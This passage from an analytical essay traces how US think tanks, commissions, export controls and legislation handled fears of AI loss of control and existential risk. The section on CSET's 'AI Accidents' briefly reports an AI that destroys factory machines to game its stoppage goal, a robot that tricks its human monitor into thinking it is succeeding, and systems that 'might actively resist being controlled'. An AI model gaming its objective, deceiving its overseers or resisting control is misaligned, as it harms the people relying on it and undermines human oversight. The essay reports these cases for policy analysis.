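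She also explained how she thought someone in government could do good without a grand plan. According to a biography of Lyndon Johnson, Robert Kennedy influenced decisions during the Cuban Missile Crisis because he thought about civilians more than the others in the room did. Toner believed that people with technical knowledge could often improve a policy slightly in the same way, by having somewhat different considerations in mind. This is one of the better arguments for quiet work, but it requires that they mention those considerations at some point, as Kennedy presumably did.

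### What CSET told officials about control

CSET published its main papers on AI safety in 2021. In the introduction to its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, CSET explained the subject as an engineering problem. Engineers can show that an aircraft is extremely unlikely to fail, but they have no comparable guarantees for machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data. CSET described AI safety as the search for technical ways to make such systems reliable. The series sorted safety problems into robustness (whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (whether human operators can analyse and understand it) and specification (whether it does what its designer intended).

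In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) used the same three categories, which they credited to the safety team at the AI company DeepMind. They illustrated the categories with a dozen short disaster stories, half of them about robustness. In one of the robustness stories, a missile defence system mistakes an odd glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches. It fires interceptors, China's radar detects them, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike.

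Their best example of a specification problem is set in a chip factory. Managers tell an AI system to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. The system overheats and destroys the chipmaking machines, each worth over $100 million. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts and so never stops unexpectedly. The company goes bankrupt. Their example applies MIRI's 2016 warning about incomplete goals to a single company. They added that researchers had repeatedly seen such behaviour in the laboratory, including a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding.

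Arnold and Toner gave loss of control in the strict sense one sentence, on page 15 of 21. After explaining that AI may act too fast for people to intervene, they wrote that a system "might even actively resist being controlled", either because someone designed it that way or because it learned to do so in training. They followed this with a story about an autopilot. Faulty wiring makes the plane bank hard, the pilots pull back on the controls, and a stabilising feature softens their commands until the plane hits a hotel. The story illustrates resistance that engineers designed into the system. Arnold and Toner gave no example of a system that learns to resist, which is the more disturbing possibility.

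The paper does not mention extinction, because every scenario in it had to involve technology that already existed or likely soon would, which ruled out superintelligence. It also says that future versions of AI might be "less accident-prone", though this is not guaranteed.

The think tank described a missile exchange with China, though it did not describe a machine with aims of its own. *National Defense* magazine, in *How AI Could Go*, retold this Bering Strait story as a "doomsday" example and quoted Toner on why the military was a particularly high-risk area. So a Washington think tank could talk about doomsday in 2021 and get respectful coverage, provided the doomsday came from missiles and a software error.

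How much was lost depends on what officials would have done with the stronger warning. Arnold and Toner recommended a shared record of AI accidents and near misses, money for safety research, standards and a national facility for testing AI, and cooperation across borders, perhaps even with China. They pointed out that almost none of the billions spent on AI research each year went to safety. CSET had been asking for test facilities and safety standards since 2019. Someone afraid of extinction would want all of this too, and Mallah and MIRI had requested much the same research funding in 2016.

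The accident record fits the fear of extinction least well. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and changed the next plane, which works only if people survive to make the changes. Reports of near misses could still warn that a system was becoming hard to control, if whoever kept the record asked for them. But *AI Accidents* would probably lead readers to think of AI as something like aviation, where the early disasters are terrible and the industry learns from them. A reader who thought the first serious failure might kill everyone would want stricter rules before anyone built the system, and Arnold and Toner did not discuss limiting what companies could train.

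### Whether it was a disguise

A suspicious reader could instead conclude that the security language disguised the funder's fear of catastrophe. The funder chose a director who knew the argument for extinction risk, praised the new centre's ability to communicate carefully, and paid it to write about China and brittle software.

Most of the people who did the work don't fit that account. Open Philanthropy introduced seven of Matheny's colleagues on its grant page, and only Toner had an obvious connection to the safety community. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, so he didn't need a hidden motive to write about Chinese AI. James Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Georgetown University also listed people from DeepMind and OpenAI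 among the early staff, and their motives are harder to guess from their job titles.

The leaders did not conceal their connections either. The funder's reasons were online from the day of the launch. In October 2019 Matheny gave a public lecture in Cambridge on the centre's approach to AI and national security, hosted by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2025 Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, told 80,000 Hours that the centre did not come in with an agenda and tried to "tell it like it is". She is not a neutral witness, but anyone could have found these connections with a web search.

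An analyst can sincerely believe everything in a paper on semiconductors even if somebody else decided that the centre would publish on semiconductors and not on superintelligence. This one grant gave CSET an average of $11 million a year, and paying one or two researchers to work on Wiblin's question would have used very little of it. The likely objection is that a paper on machines escaping human control might have hurt CSET's reputation by making a Pentagon official doubt its thirty papers on other subjects. Nobody tested this in 2019, so nobody knows whether it would have happened. Open Philanthropy recommended another $46.9 million for CSET in 2021, so it seems to have been satisfied with the centre's choices.

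Toner told Wiblin and Harris that conversations with policymakers drove many of CSET's choices of topic, a more ordinary explanation than concealment or fear of ridicule. Responding to policymakers' interests made CSET useful, but officials seldom ask for a briefing on something they have never considered, so the centre was unlikely to take up a danger that nobody in government had heard much about. In 2019 many officials were asking about competition with China, so much of the centre's early work was on that subject.

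## Competition with China: the AI commission and the chip export controls

While running CSET, Jason Matheny served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In March 2021 the commission called for far more spending on AI so that China would not overtake the United States. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the machinery for making them. Officials defended both steps as ways to stay ahead of a rival, but some safety-motivated people regard the chip controls as one of their movement's main achievements.

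### Eight chapters on winning, one paragraph on general AI

Congress told the commission to study how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI, according to the law quoted in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021). A commissioner who talked about staying ahead of China was therefore doing what Congress had asked, whatever other fears he had.

Eight of the sixteen chapters in NSCAI's *The Final Report* come under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition". The page numbers in the commission's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, give a rough measure of the space each subject got.

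| Subject | Space in the draft | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | One paragraph | Decades away, but worth working towards |
| Reliability and testing | One chapter, about 4 pages | Use only systems that people have good reason to trust |
| Autonomous weapons, escalation and arms control | One chapter, about 9 pages | Talk to Russia and China, but reject a ban |
| Technology competition | Eight chapters, more than 47 pages | Stay ahead in talent, research, chips and other technologies |

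Page counts are a rough measure of emphasis. If anything, they understate the report's focus on competition, because much of its first half is about military advantage.

The commission's draft paragraph on general AI said that general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. Breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but the United States "should not shy away from" working towards them. The paragraph did not discuss whether people could control such systems. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had also thought general AI was decades away, but it had described the fear of losing control before setting it aside. In the final version, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, general AI is a short item on a list of research frontiers, near one about running AI on small devices. In the same chapter, the commission admitted that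 forecasting was difficult and wrote that five years earlier few people would have predicted software that writes almost like a human.

The commission took accidents more seriously, mainly as a risk in war. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* explained how two countries could slide into a conflict neither wanted. A weapon might not work as intended, two sides' systems might interact in untested ways, or a person or machine might misread a signal. Faster fighting would also leave less time to calm things down. This is close to Danzig's argument about emergent effects. The phrase "loss of control" appears in the chapter, but in a passage about stopping the spread of autonomous weapons, and it does not refer to AI that resists correction.

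The commission rejected a treaty banning autonomous weapons because states had not agreed on a definition, nobody could check compliance without inspecting secret code, and it did not expect Russia and China to keep their promises. But it wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify those promises either, but the commission thought they could still help, because a country that believes its rivals are keeping humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launches.

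It also proposed talks with Russia and China, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea, and "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop a system from escalating without human approval. It considered sharing safety devices with both countries, as the United States had done in the 1970s when it gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission.

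Arms control experts from outside the commission helped to get some of this into the chapter. They met its representatives in November 2020 and asked for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires and talks with Moscow and Beijing. According to Klare, the commission adopted all of these ideas in some form. He had an interest in saying so, because he was writing for the Arms Control Association, which had organised the meeting, but the proposals do appear in the chapter. The experts had made specific requests and had warned about accidental nuclear war, which the commission's military readers already feared.

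Safety groups had also written to the commission, including the Future of Life Institute (2020), which submitted a joint comment with two other organisations urging it to balance the pursuit of advantage against the dangers of arms races, accidental escalation, proliferation and malicious use. The commission addressed most of these dangers in its chapter on weapons. It acknowledged that competition could push states to field untested systems, but worried mainly about Russia and China doing so. CSET's funder, by contrast, had thought America's own pursuit of superiority was part of the problem.

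Matheny's influence on any of this is hard to judge from a report by a whole commission, and he may have argued for more on general AI and lost. But having a member who knew the argument about existential risk was not enough to get that argument into the paragraph where it belonged.

### What the government restricted in October 2022

The commission had advised the government to stay at least two generations ahead of its rivals in chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together in a data centre, so a country that cannot buy or make such chips will struggle to train the most capable models, however good its researchers are.

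The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, acted in stages. It first told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022 that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The October rule went much further:

- Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced computing chips, or computers that contained them.
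- The rule covered certain equipment for making chips, so that China could not simply build the chips itself.
- It covered other goods if the buyer meant to use them in a supercomputer or for certain kinds of chip production.
- It restricted what American citizens and companies could do to help chipmaking in China.

The bureau also applied the rule outside the United States. It covered foreign-made goods that were the "direct product" of American technology, software or factory equipment, according to DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). A Taiwanese factory that used American tools to make an advanced chip could therefore need the US government's permission to sell it to a Chinese customer. Senior officials called the controls a paradigm shift in policy towards China, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*.

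The government's reasons were military. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the law firm Thompson Hine's summary of the bureau's announcement, reports that the bureau noted that supercomputers can improve data analysis, including through AI, and that China was quickly building very powerful ones with military uses. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make "high-end chips used in military applications". Helen Toner recalled in her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that early messaging also stressed human rights abuses.

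Toner thought neither reason fitted the rule very well. She explained that drones carry small chips, not the large ones used in data centres, and that police can run face recognition without enormous clusters of processors. Controls on the largest chips make more sense as a way to stop China from building very advanced AI, and supporters later defended them on that ground.

### What the record shows about motives

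This mismatch makes it plausible that officials had an unstated motive, though Commerce had named supercomputers and AI from the start, and supercomputers do have military uses. It doesn't show that the motive was fear of losing control of AI. Someone could want to keep advanced AI from China because it might escape human control or because it would make China powerful, and the resulting rule would look the same.

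CSET's research is the best-documented contribution from an institution with safety-motivated funding. Toner said the centre began in 2019 by asking which inputs drive progress in AI, and looked closely at the machines that make chips. Export controls work only if the other country can't buy the same thing elsewhere. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and American companies sell most of the software for designing chips. By withholding these products, the United States could slow China's own chip industry and keep the country dependent on American chips. The US government later restricted this equipment. Toner said CSET's work had concentrated on the machines, and she thought the case for restricting the chips themselves was more complicated.

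Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites reporting by *WIRED* that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. All three worked in Joe Biden's White House. Transformer connects only Matheny with research on existential risk. Chhabra and Buchanan may have wanted the controls for exactly the reasons the government gave. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

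Muehlhauser claims that quiet work by safety-motivated people helped to produce the controls, but a claim of credit is weaker evidence than a memo or a meeting record. In an effective altruism forum discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter recalled people hailing the controls as a great success of the movement's policy work. The commenter had thought the controls harmful at the time, and the celebration was one reason they expected the movement's later AI policy efforts to do more harm than good.

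Washington had other reasons to act. The first Trump administration had already acted against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei, and according to Toner, "China bad" was one of the few things that people in American politics could agree on. Some sort of chip restriction was probably coming anyway. Safety-motivated people probably had more influence on its design, by identifying which machines China could not replace, than on the decision to confront China. This is an inference, but it fits the participants' accounts better than the idea that they captured American trade policy.

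### Chips as a way to oversee training

Some supporters of the chip controls had a further purpose that the government did not mention. The Washington worker who had written online about the size of the policy network said there had been direct successes in reducing China's access to chips, and called this a prerequisite for US oversight of how people build and use AI.

The reasoning is that software is very hard to regulate because anyone can copy an algorithm. The commission itself had pointed out that this makes it difficult to stop AI weapons from spreading. Advanced chips, by contrast, are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and a developer needs a great many to train a large model. A government that knows where the chips are has a fair idea of who could be training one. It could then, in principle, require safety tests before a large training run, an idea connected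 to later proposals to track AI hardware. But this rule would be of limited use if developers could move to a country with plenty of chips and no such rule, so on this view export controls come before safety rules.

The October rule achieved only the first step. Officials can learn from a licence application who wants to buy chips, but not what the buyer will train or whether anyone can control the result. The rule also did not limit what American companies could train at home, where most of the leading models came from. Someone worried about loss of control would have seen the rule as preparation for a policy that did not yet exist.

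The controls could also push China to build its own chip industry, and the United States would then eventually lose its influence over Chinese AI training. Toner favoured restrictions on chipmaking equipment because they make such an industry harder to build. She thought officials had enforced these restrictions rather poorly while the debate focused on the chips themselves.

### Whether talk of a race makes a race

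In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which remains the best-known case against describing AI development as a competition. They distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it favours speed over careful discussion and casts other countries as enemies when their help is needed. It can also start a race or make an existing one worse, since each side speeds up in response to the other's rhetoric. In an actual race, developers are tempted to cut corners on safety, and governments are more likely to come into conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worried about what a winner might do with its power.

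If they were right, anyone who argued from competition because they feared loss of control risked making that danger worse.

Later events give the objection some support. The AI commission dismissed general AI in a paragraph in 2021, but in November 2024 a different advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI its top recommendation to Congress, as MeriTalk reported. Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Schmidt had founded, described the contest with China over general AI as intense and judged that the Chinese Communist Party's system was better organised for it in terms of national ambition (SCSP, 2025). According to Transformer, senior Biden officials had by then come to believe that the first country to develop general AI might gain a lasting advantage. Safety-motivated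 people had worried for years that officials would react to the idea of powerful AI in this way.

However, ChatGPT had appeared in between, and it would have made officials more interested in general AI regardless of what anyone had said about China. The rhetoric about China probably had more influence on what officials thought general AI was for than on whether they noticed it.

If China is racing towards general AI, American officials are describing a race they did not create, but whether China is racing is disputed. Transformer, whose article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, found no mention of general AI in China's main plan for using AI across its economy. China's latest five-year plan mentions it only cautiously, and the government has not gathered computing power in one place, as a serious national attempt would require. Several Chinese companies do say they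 want to build general AI, but they spend a fraction of what their American rivals spend. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The article's only direct evidence that American rhetoric affects Chinese debate is one remark from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that Washington's talk of global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. The remark describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted.

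Defenders of the controls reply that slowing a rival down gains time. Whether it does depends on who is ahead and what the leader does next. Suppose American companies would build a dangerously capable system in year 10 and Chinese companies in year 12. If the controls delay China until year 15, the Americans could pause for up to five years to work on safety without losing first place, instead of two. If they don't pause, the first dangerous system still arrives in year 10, and the controls have delayed only the second. And if talk of a race makes the Americans finish in year 8, the world has two fewer years to prepare.

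So the reply works only if somebody uses the extra time, and it is hard to argue for that by appealing to competition. An official who has spent years telling Congress that America must win will find it hard to explain why American companies should stop while they are ahead. The government could in principle have restricted chips without talking about a race, but the people who wanted the restrictions had found that such talk worked.

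Toner doubts that the controls provoked China as much as critics think. She said Chinese leaders had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try something like this, and that the measures against ZTE and Huawei confirmed it. China's first response in 2022 was fairly mild. She thought the equipment controls had made little difference to relations, but was less sure about the chip controls.

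Researchers disagree about whether racing is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 careers guide, warned that rapid development was already leading companies to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents or war. Sarah Kreps argued in the same collection that the main danger lies in the long, uncertain period before general AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other, so faster development could make the world more stable. Her argument does little to address the fear that nobody can control the system once it exists.

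### The controls in 2026

Donald Trump kept the language of competition when he returned to office in January 2025, but his advisers gave it a different meaning. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology. Toner noted that if winning means a larger share of the chip market, selling chips to China counts as winning. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that general AI was imminent, which removed the main reason for keeping large clusters of chips away from China.

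Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then arranged for the company to sell China its powerful H200 chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. In 2026 the head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to approve these sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

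Policy changed again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a gap in the controls that lets Chinese companies without chips rent time on someone else's. The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). It also requires licences for five more countries, as the trade publication CyberScoop reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A day later Nvidia, which Huang had left the previous week, announced that it would stop selling H200s to China even though it had permission to sell them.

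The means of control that some safety-motivated people wanted has therefore survived Trump's return to office, and in one respect it has grown. To enforce the new rule, officials will need to learn who is renting large amounts of computing power abroad, which they would also need to know to oversee AI training. But the stated aim is still to keep sensitive technology away from rivals. Safety was never part of the official case, so when Trump's advisers allowed H200 exports, they only had to redefine what it meant to win the competition with China and did not have to argue against a safety purpose.

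An openly stated safety purpose might not have lasted either. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Sacks defended the decision by saying the order had "hamstrung" American companies in a race with China.

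## The exception: Congress writes existential risk into law in 2022

In December 2022, two months after the chip rule, Congress passed a law about human extinction that does not mention China. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act directs the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could set back civilisation or end humanity, and to plan how to feed and shelter Americans after a catastrophe. Its sponsors were Rob Portman of Ohio, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, and Gary Peters of Michigan, its Democratic chair, who held a hearing on AI the following March. The two senators seem to have had very little trouble getting extinction into federal law, although many safety-motivated people assumed that officials would find the subject too absurd to discuss.

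### What counts as existential

The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

Congress's definition of existential risk covers only extinction, so it is narrower than the one researchers use. If AI systems permanently took over the world's governments but kept everyone alive, many researchers would call this an existential catastrophe. Under the Act it would only be a global catastrophe, like a very bad pandemic. This makes little practical difference, since the department has to assess both kinds of risk, but the statute gives readers no indication that a permanent loss of control might matter as much as extinction.

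The Act gives examples of the threats it covers: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. It never names AI, which falls under the last item. "Accidental" threats could include losing control of an AI system.

### How the bill shrank

Portman and Peters introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. In early July Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, offered the same text in the House as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022). Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate House version later that month. That version went to a subcommittee on economic development, public buildings and emergency management, according to ProPublica's *H.R.8574* (2022).

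The Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August. In October its supporters tried to add it to the Senate's defence bill as part of a package of homeland security measures, according to the Congressional Record (2022). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach smaller measures to it. The Act became law as part of that year's defence bill on 23 December.

Congress changed the bill considerably before passing it. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) shows the first draft alongside the committee's revision, which makes comparison with the final law easy.

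| | First draft, June 2022 | Enacted law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The president, supported by a new committee of senior officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| Director of National Intelligence | A member of the committee | Not among the officials to consult |
| Risk assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
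| Forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Early warning | A review of how well the government can detect threats | Omitted |
| Keeping the government running | A separate report | Omitted |
| Caring for the public | A strategy, a plan to carry it out and a national exercise | A strategy added to existing federal plans, and an exercise |

The most important omission for AI is probably the review of early warning. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had counted on officials to notice when general AI was getting close, and a review could have shown whether anyone was still watching for it.

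Congress also removed a mention of extinction from its definition of catastrophic threats, though it kept the definition of existential risk and ordered the department to assess it. Congress seems to have made the changes more to fit an unusual subject into an existing agency than out of embarrassment about extinction. In their planning, officials must still assume that a disaster has destroyed several levels of critical infrastructure, that state and local governments barely function, and that the military cannot do much to help. But the Act gave the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

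### AI "being abused", and AI "gone awry"

The senators were willing to discuss extinction, but mostly described the danger from AI as misuse. In its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wrote that some threats could destroy civilisation or "lead to human extinction". A few sentences later it gave AI as an example of a technology "being abused" in a way that poses a catastrophic risk, citing the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies such risks.

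The committee also cited the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US government on long-term trends. In March 2021 the council had reported that technology can both create and reduce existential risk. So the phrase "existential risk" was already acceptable in at least one part of the national security establishment.

Peters gave new diseases, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares as examples, but not AI, in the opening of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*. AI was more prominent in the committee's announcement of the August vote, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*. It repeated the phrase about abuse but also warned that the government was unprepared for "AI systems gone awry", and Portman spoke of "runaway uses"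 of AI.

These phrases are hard to interpret. "Gone awry" suggests a failure that nobody intended, which could mean loss of control or just a fault in software that runs a power grid. "Runaway uses" is even vaguer. The senators evidently did not think of AI only as a weapon, but they did not publicly explain how a system might go wrong by itself.

Outside supporters made a similar choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* backed the bill and recalled Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. On machine learning, the federation worried about "power hungry dictators" and about bioterrorists who might take an algorithm meant to find cures and use it to find viruses that resist them, but it did not mention the possibility of an AI system acting against its own makers.

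### Who asked for it

Portman said he sponsored the bill because COVID-19 had shown that the country was unprepared for some deadly risks. That is reason enough to sponsor it, but it doesn't explain why the bill uses the term "existential risk," which Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Researchers in his field had long wanted governments to estimate the likelihood of even very improbable disasters, and someone involved in drafting the bill had probably read some of their work.

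At least one interest group lobbied on both the Senate and House bills, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk*. One of the group's four lobbyists was a former FEMA official who had worked temporarily for the Senate committee that handled the bill. ProPublica does not list the group's donors or what the group asked for, so it is unclear from this record whether safety-motivated people paid for the lobbying.

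John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of lawyers and other advocates concerned with existential risk. He wrote that their movement had recently helped establish new legal mechanisms on AI safety and existential risk. The claim is general, so it is weak evidence about any one law.

People in effective altruism were unsure who was involved in the bill. In *New US Senate Bill on X-Risk Mitigation*, an online forum discussion from when the bill was new, one participant called the bill a win and asked whether people in their networks had helped. Another recommended that the community make no public, coordinated effort to influence it, at least for now, and understood that the drafters knew about effective altruism and could ask for help if they wanted it.

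This exchange is useful because it predates the change in attitudes in 2023. The bill addressed one of the movement's central concerns, partly in the movement's own language, yet the advice was still to keep a low profile. That advice was about lobbying, not about mentioning extinction, and it may have been sensible, since an outside campaign could have made an uncontroversial bill look like a niche project. Some safety-motivated people probably did help behind the scenes, but the evidence falls well short of proving it.

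### Why nobody laughed

There is little sign that anyone ridiculed the sponsors. Ten senators attended the committee meeting, including Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Because they voted by voice, none of them had to go on record for or against the bill. In *Global Existential Risks*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Pielke (2024) took the Act's first assessment seriously and called some of its conclusions important.

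The bill may have escaped ridicule partly because few people were paying attention. It seems to have had little press coverage, and even its supporters got its name wrong. The committee's press office called it the Global Catastrophic Risk *Mitigation* Act, and the Federation of American Scientists called it the *Preparedness* Act.

Advocates who raised existential risk with lawmakers directly may have met impatience more often than mockery. One of the people Bliss interviewed said lawmakers often asked how they could think about existential risk with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". This response is discouraging, but it does much less damage than ridicule, because the advocate has only wasted a meeting and can try again when more urgent problems have eased.

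The Act therefore weakens the claim that people lost credibility in Washington merely by saying "extinction". It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened to someone who told a senator that AI might kill everyone. The sponsors listed hazards, several of which are plainly real, and a listener who thought the fear of AI was silly could support the bill because of pandemics. The law could have had exactly the same wording even if Congress had decided to ignore AI completely.

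Portman was also unusually safe from embarrassment because he was a senior Republican about to retire, whereas a young think tank analyst had a career to lose. The pandemic had recently killed more than a million Americans, so officials were probably more willing to think about unlikely disasters than they had been in 2019.

The bill also didn't threaten any company's business. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee concluded that it would have no regulatory impact, and the Congressional Budget Office found no mandates on private companies. If Portman and Peters had tried to make AI developers prove that they could control their systems, companies would have had a good reason to portray the fear of extinction as science fiction.

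Even so, the bill suggests that by 2022 advocates had a fairly easy way to be candid. They could have told a Senate office that AI belonged on a list with pandemics and nuclear war, and that one danger was that people could lose control of it. The office would not have had to accept that losing control was likely, or that AI was the most important item on the list.

### What RAND found in 2024

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research centre run by RAND, a large policy research organisation, to carry out the assessment. The resulting report was *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). RAND publicised it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline for reporting to Congress.

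Congress had asked for estimates of how likely each threat was, where that was feasible. This is fairly simple for natural disasters, which have left a geological record. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a volcanic supereruption at 0.000067 a year. Over the 30 years that Congress wanted the assessment to cover, this comes to about

30 × 0.000067 ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2 percent. For an asteroid about three kilometres wide, which hits the Earth roughly once in ten million years, the chance is about three in a million.

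The summary gave no figure for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, calling it "deeply uncertain" because it depends on human decisions and there is little evidence or rigorous modelling to go on. According to Bliss, the philosopher Toby Ord had estimated in 2020 that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

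RAND's researchers had good reason not to adopt a number like Ord's as their own. But they did report a range of published estimates for nuclear war this century, which also depends on human decisions, from negligible to more than 80 percent. A similar range for AI in the same summary would have shown officials both how seriously some experts took the danger and how much experts disagreed.

Willis and colleagues went further than the senators had in 2022 in describing what AI might do. They thought it could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments and economies, and potentially lead to "human disempowerment". They included "unaligned artificial general intelligence" in a chart alongside asteroids and pandemics. Their list of possible ways to reduce the risk included pausing AI development until safety protocols were in place, though they did not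 specifically recommend it.

The Act was only partly responsible for this. By 2024 many leading scientists had publicly warned about extinction from AI, and Jason Matheny, by then RAND's president, was among the people the researchers thanked for advice. But Congress had asked about accidental as well as intentional threats, so the researchers could cover loss of control without going beyond their instructions.

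They also found that the Act's main remedies were a poor fit for AI. Apart from the assessment, most of what Congress ordered was meant to help people after a disaster. The researchers suggested ways to improve response and recovery for every other hazard, such as stockpiling food before a nuclear war, but wrote "not applicable" for AI because nobody knew what form a catastrophe would take. Emergency supplies would be of little use if people permanently lost control of AI, so the government would have to act before anyone built the dangerous system, and the Act gave no agency the power to do that.

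## Jason Matheny's Senate testimony of March 2023

On 8 March 2023, twelve weeks before the extinction statement, Jason Matheny, by then president of RAND, told the Senate's homeland security committee how AI could endanger the United States. Gary Peters, who had helped put existential risk into federal law three months earlier, chaired the hearing. Matheny knew the argument about existential risk, but he spent the morning on what hostile governments and criminals might do with AI. Peters's last question was about more powerful systems, and Matheny began his answer with "I do not know". Oliver Habryka later cited the answer as an example of evasion.

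### Dangers with a person behind them

In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) named three dangers "for which we are currently unprepared": new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. He thought they were unusually hard for a government to handle because private companies develop the technology, it changes faster than policy does, and few of the people who can assess it work on national security. Spies also can't easily tell a harmless use of AI from a malicious one.

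Matheny gave more detail under questioning, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said that people were paying attention to chatbots that write poems, but that the same models write computer code and could give many more people the kind of cyber weapons that only states then had. He also said that the most virulent or transmissible pathogens are ones that people construct, and that AI could speed up that work.

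All of these are examples of misuse. Matheny's written statement came closest to discussing loss of control in a recommendation on federal purchasing, where he wanted to stop AI systems "from misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries".

Later that year, Connor Leahy and a colleague at the AI company Conjecture attacked advocates who hide their real beliefs about AI, in *Lying is cowardice not strategy* (2023). A commenter on the essay had recently interviewed safety-motivated policy people for a grant evaluation. The commenter said that most of those who argued for regulation because of bioweapons did believe in that danger, but were more worried about AI taking over and talked about bioweapons because the case was easier to defend. The commenter did not consider this lying, and did not name Matheny.

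### The eight recommendations

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council claimed that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Matheny's list is a good test of that claim because he justified it by citing only misuse and competition. If the claim is right, the list should also do a lot to address loss of control.

| Matheny's recommendation | Would it also reduce loss of control? |
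|---|---|
| 1. Keep the Department of Homeland Security's cyber strategies and test attacks up to date with AI | Hardly. Well-defended networks would be harder for an AI system to break into, but developers could still build one they can't control |
| 2. Make international AI standards put privacy, security and safety first | Possibly, depending on what "safety" covers. His stated aim was to hinder surveillance states |
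| 3. Consider a regulatory framework for AI | Yes, if the regulator looks for it |
| 4. Treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure, and consider tracking where it goes and what it does | Yes |
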